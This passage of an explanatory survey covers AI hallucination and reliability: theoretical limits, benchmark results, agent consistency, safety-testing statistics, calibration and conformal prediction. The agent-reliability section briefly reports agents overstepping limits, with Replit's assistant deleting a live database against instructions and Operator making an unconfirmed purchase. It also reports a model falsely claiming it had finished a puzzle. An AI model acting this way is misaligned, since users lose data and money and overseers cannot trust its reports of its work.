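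This is good evidence that ordinary grading discourages developers from adopting such methods, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining hallucination is due to grading. OpenAI's web summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, claims only that hallucinations persist "partly" for this reason. There may also be causes inside the networks. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that ten small open models had internal signals that a question was unanswerable, but these were often too weak to stop the model from answering.

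### A question that any given program gets wrong

Another group of results comes from the theory of computation and assumes nothing about training. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim that every computable language model must hallucinate. They use Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to prove that no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds.

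Let F be any program that always stops and answers Yes or No. We ask it questions of the form "If program P receives its own text as input, will it print Yes?" We write a program D that receives the text of a program, asks F this question about that program, and prints the opposite of F's answer. If we give D its own text, D prints No when F answers Yes and prints Yes when F answers No, so F's answer about D is wrong in both cases.

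We could add the right answer about D to F as a special case, but that makes a new program, and we can write a new D for it. F must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because a list of exceptions could fix any finite number of errors. However, infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all questions, and the argument gives no error rate.

The argument also doesn't depend on how F works. F could be a neural network, a theorem prover, a set of handwritten rules or a combination of them. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, states that the internal architecture is irrelevant. Because the diagonal argument applies equally to symbolic systems, it isn't a reason to prefer them.

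Some domains escape this limit. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. An algorithm exists that correctly decides whether any such statement is true. A symbolic program can run that algorithm exactly, which is a real advantage, but it depends on the domain being simple enough to have a correct algorithm, and using symbols doesn't guarantee that.

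### What does abstention cost?

Imamura mainly asks what happens when F may also answer "I don't know". A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the interesting question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

We can adapt the earlier example to include abstention. D still prints No if F answers Yes, and Yes if F answers No, but now it also prints Yes if F abstains. F can avoid an error about D only by abstaining. If it does, the correct answer is Yes, which anyone can find by running D.

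Some programs never stop, so if F ran every program it couldn't otherwise judge, it would never stop on those. F could instead run each program for up to one minute, report the output if the program finished, and abstain otherwise. This system would never be wrong, and a longer limit would let it answer more questions, but any limit will be too short for some programs.

Imamura states the general result using pairs of sets that are "computably inseparable": no program that always stops can answer Yes for everything in one set and No for everything in the other, whatever it answers elsewhere. One such pair is the statements that can be proved and the statements that can be refuted in any consistent formal theory of arithmetic that has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply.

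Each statement in either set has a finite proof or disproof, and a program that searched all possible proofs would eventually find it. Yet no program that always stops can answer all of them correctly, even if it is allowed to abstain on every statement the theory leaves open. It would have to give up on some searches that would have succeeded. This limit also applies to automated theorem provers. A proof checker can reliably confirm a proof it is given, but that doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

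Imamura does not claim any new mathematics here, and the inseparability of provable and refutable statements has been known since the 1950s. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a medical or legal assistant would need to abstain. I see no reason to think this limit explains much of what goes wrong in ordinary use, since errors such as inventing a birthday don't involve undecidable problems.

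### Do the assumptions fit systems with tools and retrieval?

The birthday proof treats missing dates as if someone drew them after training. This step fails for a system that looks up the date in a register, because the system receives new information after training. Kalai and colleagues' general inequality still holds for a model with search, but if the search results let the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, err_iiv is small and so is the bound. They add that search does not fully solve the problem. Some birthdays are not listed anywhere, and ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

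Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about a document supplied with the question, such as a letter to summarise, because a program able to check the output against the document could filter out the mistakes. Their analysis also supports consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training data. The Nature paper also describes a database of publication titles as more reliable than a neural network. This supports using symbolic components, though the benefit here comes from exact storage and lookup rather than logical reasoning.

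Other theorems concern how much of a language a model can cover. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce some valid text. But Das and Srivastava describe a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showing that a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even where it is impossible to identify the language. So valid output can be guaranteed in that setting if the model doesn't also have to be able to produce everything valid.

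In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that the transformer design sets a critical depth of reasoning beyond which no amount of training can raise the accuracy ceiling. One can calculate this depth from the number of layers and the width of the network, and it was between 19 and 31 for twelve transformer designs. Further training on ideal examples recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

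These numbers are hard to reconcile with the sums of more than 2,000 steps that GPT-5 completed in Sinha and colleagues' test, unless depth means something very different in the thesis. Even if the ceiling is real, it doesn't apply to a system that passes the work to a calculator or another program. Guo reports that systems with tools outperform the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software tasks, at about a third of the cost. Reasoning depth may not explain this difference, because tools also let a system run its code and see whether it works. The thesis supports designing systems with tools, which a data-centric model can learn to use.

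### What do the theorems leave open?

The computability results rule out a program that always stops, answers every question in a rich enough domain, and is never wrong. The statistical results rule out a base model that matches the patterns of its training text without inventing facts. Neither set of results rules out a system that makes one mistake in a million answers, or one that never errs within a limited domain and abstains outside it.

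How much abstention helps depends on which questions the model declines to answer. If the birthday algorithm, which guesses wrongly on about 20% of questions, abstained on a random 20% of all questions, about 20% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. If it abstained only on questions about people missing from its training data, it would answer the same share of questions and get them all right. The theorems don't determine where a real model falls between these extremes, so that has to be measured.

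## How reliable are current models in practice?

The best models of late 2026 get more factual questions right than those of a year earlier and can finish longer tasks. They are much less dependable when someone repeats a task or rewords it. Several popular tests also contain errors, which makes progress hard to measure.

### Wrong answers and declined answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to measure how many facts a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. The difficult questions cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, ranks models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model loses no points for declining, so the scoring resembles the penalties that Kalai and colleagues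 recommend.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a figure Artificial Analysis calls its hallucination rate. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score was only 46, which implies that it answered 22% incorrectly. That is almost five times as many errors as Carbon made. Excluding partial answers, about one in four of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

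A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful either. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it got fewer than half the questions right. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined to answer almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

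Scores on the older set rose quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. The top score was 33 in its April 2026 table and 44 in September. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores, since 86 models did almost equally well on public and private questions.

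These percentages describe hard questions that test recall, so they aren't error rates for everyday use. Accuracy also depends on the task and the tools available. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved accuracy on Google's own benchmark, where Google's model ranked first, but that accuracy on tasks involving images was below 50%.

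### Repeated runs and reworded requests

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, edit files or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

They ran every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. The results still varied, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently when a server handles several requests together.

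In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four most accurate agents succeeded 75% to 80% of the time and scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistency. Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result and either 0.36 or 0.04 if the results are mixed, so an average of 0.83 means that between 18% and 27% of tasks had mixed results. The least accurate agent succeeded only 17% of the time but scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently. The other ten agents scored between 0.55 and 0.73.

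The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each task as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. These were natural variations, not adversarial examples, which people design to make a model fail. Only two of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The most accurate agent kept 90%, which would lower an 80% success rate to 72%.

In another test, Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agents' tool calls. Twelve agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that models handle technical failures well. But the test was mild, because the testing software in their published pseudocode retries each failed call up to three times. The stated probabilities imply that only about 2% of calls ended in a fault that the agent had to deal with.

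After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In recent models, especially Claude models, average confidence has moved closer to the actual success rate. An average doesn't show a user which results to check, so the researchers also measured how often a success had a higher confidence rating than a failure. Random ratings would score 50%. The best agent on this measure scored 75%, but the most accurate agent scored only 54%.

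### What does an 80% time horizon mean?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on tasks drawn mainly from software engineering and research, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour should succeed on about four in five tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need much more or less time.

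METR estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the 50% figure to about 12 hours. Even so, the 80% horizon had grown roughly a hundredfold in three years. It remained far shorter than the 50% horizon, and the model fails about half the time on tasks as long as the headline figure of many hours.

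The longest time horizons are the least certain. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks, it acknowledged that few were too hard for the newest models. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A model working at its 80% horizon fails one time in five. Safety-critical engineering requires far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest level in an international safety standard, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Most of the model's failures would only waste someone's time, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But even the agent that broke rules least often in Princeton's table did so in about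 1% of tasks, according to the language model that judged them. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Extending METR's curve gives a rough idea of how short tasks would have to be for a model to complete them more reliably. A logistic curve (the S-shaped kind METR uses) through the two February estimates for Opus 4.6 reaches 99% success at tasks that take a person about nine seconds. This extrapolation goes well beyond what the data can support, and a few faulty tasks could distort it. Still, a 50% horizon of many hours clearly doesn't imply near-perfect performance on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

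### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Belle and Marcus cite, argued that models fail on long tasks because their ability to reason breaks down. The study tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

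A program checked every move the models made in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 and fell to near zero with more. Close to the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

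A sharp drop doesn't by itself show that reasoning has broken down. By LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% chance of error on every move would solve the 5-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle only 8%. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude typically made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because the web contains fewer examples of that puzzle.

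The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It made three main objections:

- At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. Some models also cut their lists short on purpose.
- The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the study counted these cases as failures.
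- When asked for a program that prints the moves, several models could solve the puzzle with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result.

The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. Its objection about impossible puzzles was still sound. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept only the river crossings with fewer than six pairs.

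They also replied that the token limit can't explain the failures with 8 disks, since the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is convincing, because a model that runs out of tokens should produce a correct but unfinished list. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a similar example from Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. With 7 disks, which require at least 127 moves, it made an illegal move at step 23, continued to step 63 and reported that it had finished.

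The two sides also disagreed about whether models should be allowed to run code. Shojaee and colleagues argue that this would reveal nothing about a model's reasoning. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge the model alone when apps such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter. Allowing code makes sense if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but having the model list the moves is a better test for someone who has to rely on a long chain of written steps.

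Later models can carry out much longer chains of steps on at least one simpler task. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept running sums for 2,176 steps, more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks. But the sums required no planning, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 would solve the puzzle.

### Does reliability rise with capability?

Reliability broadly improves with accuracy, but more slowly. In Princeton's table, the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. Part of this link comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate agent scores higher even if its confidence carries no information.

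Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

Flaws in the benchmarks make all these comparisons less certain. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident. On GAIA, agents could look better than they were because they could find the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of their study and corrected their consistency formula, which had given zero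 to any task whose five runs did not all agree.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, but barely on GAIA, where agents have to deal with the open web. Rewording the prompts also did more harm on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

Agents have also failed seriously in real use. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks went well.

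Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone and fails unpredictably. Human review helps only if the reviewer can find the failures. If the agent's confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures, the reviewer has to check everything.

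## How much confidence can testing and calibration give?

A test score shows how often a system failed during testing. We can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on its future failure rate from that score, as long as future use resembles the tests. This works well for failures that happen once in a hundred or a thousand uses, but testing for much rarer failures takes too long.

### What does a clean test record prove?

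Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each time we use it, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is at least 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

After n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, we let p be the failure rate at which n clean trials would have a 5% probability, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

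The 95% means that if we used this method on many systems, the limit would be too low for at most one in twenty of them. It isn't the chance that this particular system meets the limit, which would also depend on what we knew about the system beforehand. Each failure during the test raises the limit, to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two. A tester who sees one failure therefore needs about 470 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

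Small benchmarks can't support strong claims even when a model gets everything right. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept from τ-bench would show only that the failure rate on such tasks is below about 11%. Running each task five times gives less evidence than running 130 different tasks once, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

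The rule also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real use, that the system stays the same, and that the tester notices every failure. For example, an adder that gets thousands of random sums right may still fail often on sums with long carries.

### Why is one failure per billion hours out of reach?

Airliners are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict requirement seems justified because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

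By the rule of three, demonstrating this requirement takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A single copy of the system would have to run for 342,000 years, or 10,000 copies for 34 years each.

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They would need about three failures, which would take 342 years, to distinguish the system from one ten times worse.

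Testing can still take far too long when engineers fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, because common bugs show up early and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

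Having several independently written programs vote on each output improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent. If three programs each failed once in 10,000 hours, and failed independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Neural networks that learn from similar data may well share mistakes too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

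Testing takes far less time in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing for the target that takes 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second. They warn that this estimate is optimistic because slow systems usually also take longer to process each input.

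### How much does prior knowledge help?

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian method, which starts from what an observer believed before the test and updates it with the results. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. We would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before we could expect an even chance of a billion more.

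Someone with good reasons to trust the system can start from a stronger belief. But if the target is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer must essentially already believe the system will meet the target. The test adds very little confidence, so most of it must come from elsewhere, such as a proof or long experience with similar designs.

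A repair can also invalidate earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty fix may introduce a new bug of any severity. The problem is worse for a neural network because retraining can change every weight, including those that produced correct behaviour.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that their basic message still held. They said that the amount of feasible testing depends on the system and the budget, so they had not set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. This doubt matters even more for a language model's summaries or advice, which often have no exact specification to mark them against.

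*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

Human drivers have few fatal crashes per mile, so it takes a lot of test driving to show that driverless cars are as safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

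A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive much farther. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. People driving in the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish how safe the cars are before they go on sale. Their calculation doesn't rule out measuring safety afterwards, from cars that already carry passengers.

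### What does Waymo's record show?

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Waymo's predecessor at Google had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. By September 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million of these miles in Traffic Injury Prevention. They compared Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Across all crash types, they had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

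This is the strongest evidence that statistics can justify confidence in a system built on learned components. The distance driven is long enough to measure injury rates, and the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Waymo employees did the analysis, but the company publishes its crash data and US regulators separately require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the work.

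The record doesn't yet settle the question of deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash during the 127 million miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the national average for human drivers. (City streets differ from the national mix of roads, so this comparison is rough.)

Waymo's cars also drive only in areas that the company has mapped and approved, so the comparison provides little evidence about snow, country roads or cities it doesn't serve. The cars combine neural networks with radar, laser sensors and detailed maps. When the software is uncertain what to do, it can request help from remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a path. The low injury rate is therefore evidence about the whole system, including its staff, rather than the networks alone.

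Waymo also changes its software often, so the 56.7 million miles combine driving by many versions. In December 2025 it recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. Combining the miles is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before, but the crash totals can't show that for the newest version, which has the fewest miles.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

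The power cut violated two assumptions behind the statistics. The rule of three treats miles as independent trials, but one event affected many cars at once. A reliability claim also covers only the failures that someone chose to count, and a car that stops in the road without hitting anything doesn't count as an injury crash, although it can delay an ambulance.

### When is a stated confidence accurate?

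A failure rate describes a whole system, but a user often wants to know how far to trust one answer. A stated confidence helps if it is calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

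Measured errors can be much larger. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked three models to give a confidence figure with each answer to PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. With the best prompt, the error on the questions the models chose to answer was about 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 31 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 50 for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

A low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

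Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B, an open model, judge whether its own answers were true. They then corrected the resulting probabilities with a simple formula, fitted on 500 questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correction cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189. But it didn't change the order of the answers, so a right answer still had a higher probability than a wrong one in 78% of pairs.

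To improve the order, Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model, which they call a selector, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. This raised the 78% to 85%. New training was necessary because no rescaling of the old scores could give better information about which answers are wrong.

### How does conformal prediction turn scores into a guarantee?

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee even if a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and limits how often the set leaves out the right answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that reads handwritten digits, where the set should miss the right digit at most 10% of the time.

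1. Set aside 99 labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct digit. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an error target α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
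4. For a new image, return every digit whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so that the set includes every digit with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives an image a 67% probability of being a 3, 24% of being an 8 and 9% of being a 5, the set contains 3 and 8. For a clear image, the set would usually contain a single digit.

The proof is short. Take the 99 calibration images together with the new one, and rank all 100 by the score of the correct digit. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in that case its score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct digit. (Ties can only raise the chance.)

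The argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the network, so a poor network gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger and less useful. If the network has learned nothing, nearly every set will contain most of the ten digits.

The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over both the choice of calibration cases and the new case. For any particular 99 calibration cases, the true rate is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. More calibration cases reduce this difference.

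An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose four fifths of the images are neatly written, and the sets contain the right digit for 95% of those but only 70% of the untidy fifth. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised. But someone with untidy handwriting faces a 30% miss rate, three times the overall rate of 10%.

We can fix this by calibrating each group separately, if we know the groups in advance and have enough labelled cases from each. A hospital that wants 90% coverage for patients with a rare disease therefore needs a calibration sample of those patients, who are hard to find. Even with such a sample, the method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for any single person or image.

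### Can the same method remove false claims?

Unlike a digit classifier, which chooses among ten options, a language model has no short list of alternatives to return. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make the answer less specific. Their system splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold.

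To set the threshold, people mark the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the system finds the least strict threshold that removes every false claim. It then uses the same ranking rule as for the digits to pick a threshold strict enough for about 90% of the calibration answers. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim.

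In their tests, Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness targets of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. The guarantee depends on the human markers being right, and it covers only what remains in the answer. If the system deletes a crucial warning about a drug, or deletes everything, the answer still counts as correct.

A related method, conformal abstention, withholds whole answers. Terven and colleagues point out that it limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, not the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the limit is 5% and a system is asked 1,000 questions. If it answers only 100 of them, 50 of those answers, or half, could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

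Testing can also put an upper limit on the error rate among released answers. One chooses a confidence threshold, checks a fresh sample of the answers that pass it, and calculates the limit as in the rule of three. If 300 released answers contain no errors, that limit is about 1%. Anyone who tries several thresholds and keeps the best has to use a stricter limit, because one threshold may look good by luck. Zong and colleagues describe a rule that makes this correction.

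### How many good answers does abstention cost?

In theory, a model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, but real models can't identify their mistakes perfectly, so they also withhold some correct answers. Zong and colleagues measured this loss by letting a model abstain and then asking for its best guess anyway.

The I-CALM method changes only the prompt, adding a request for a confidence figure, a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Terven and colleagues instead used the selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. They set the required chance of being right at 65% or 85% and averaged the results.

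The following figures, calculated from the reported rates and rounded, show what happened to every 100 questions.

| Model and questions | Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | Ordinary prompt | 97 | 45 | 52 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 | 23 | 6 |
| | I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Told the required confidence | 79 | 45 | 34 |
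| | Filter using the model's own corrected scores | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| | Trained selector | 31 | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-Open | Told the required confidence | 57 | 15 | 42 |
| | Trained selector | 10 | 5 | 4 |

I-CALM removed more than half of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers and withheld 19% of the answers the model would have got right. Simply allowing "I don't know" removed more errors but lost 53% of the right answers. With I-CALM, 36% of the released answers were still wrong. Releasing the same number of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, did slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong. I-CALM did better than this ranking on the other two models.

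The trained selector did better than the filter on TriviaQA, making about as many errors while giving ten more right answers per 100 questions. Compared with letting the model decide for itself, the selector reduced errors from 34 to 4 but lost about two fifths of the right answers.

These results also depend on the questions. Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. It released few answers, and 43% of them were wrong. At the 85% setting, where at most about 15% should have been wrong, 34% were. Under a scoring rule that penalised errors, it scored slightly worse than a system that never answered.

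Some of those errors were correct answers marked wrong, because the automatic marking accepted only listed wordings. After a person rechecked a small sample with help from ChatGPT, the selector's score on NQ-Open was close to zero, the score for never answering. The check gave no clear evidence that the selector was worth using there.

Terven and colleagues' selector had no formal guarantee, but even a conformal threshold set on TriviaQA would have lost its guarantee on NQ-Open, because the two sets of questions are not exchangeable. A company that wants a guarantee for its own customers has to grade a sample of answers to their questions, and grade a new sample when the questions or the model change.

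## What can be proved about a neural network?

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. Running every input is enough to verify a small adder, but this is impossible for photographs, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels. A proof therefore has to cover whole regions of inputs at once.

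### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the network gives a different answer. One reason such examples exist is that tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 brightness values, with weights of about 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 1/255 of full brightness and lowers the others by the same amount. The score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 6. If the other scores stay the same, the softmax formula multiplies the odds of "cat" by more than 300.

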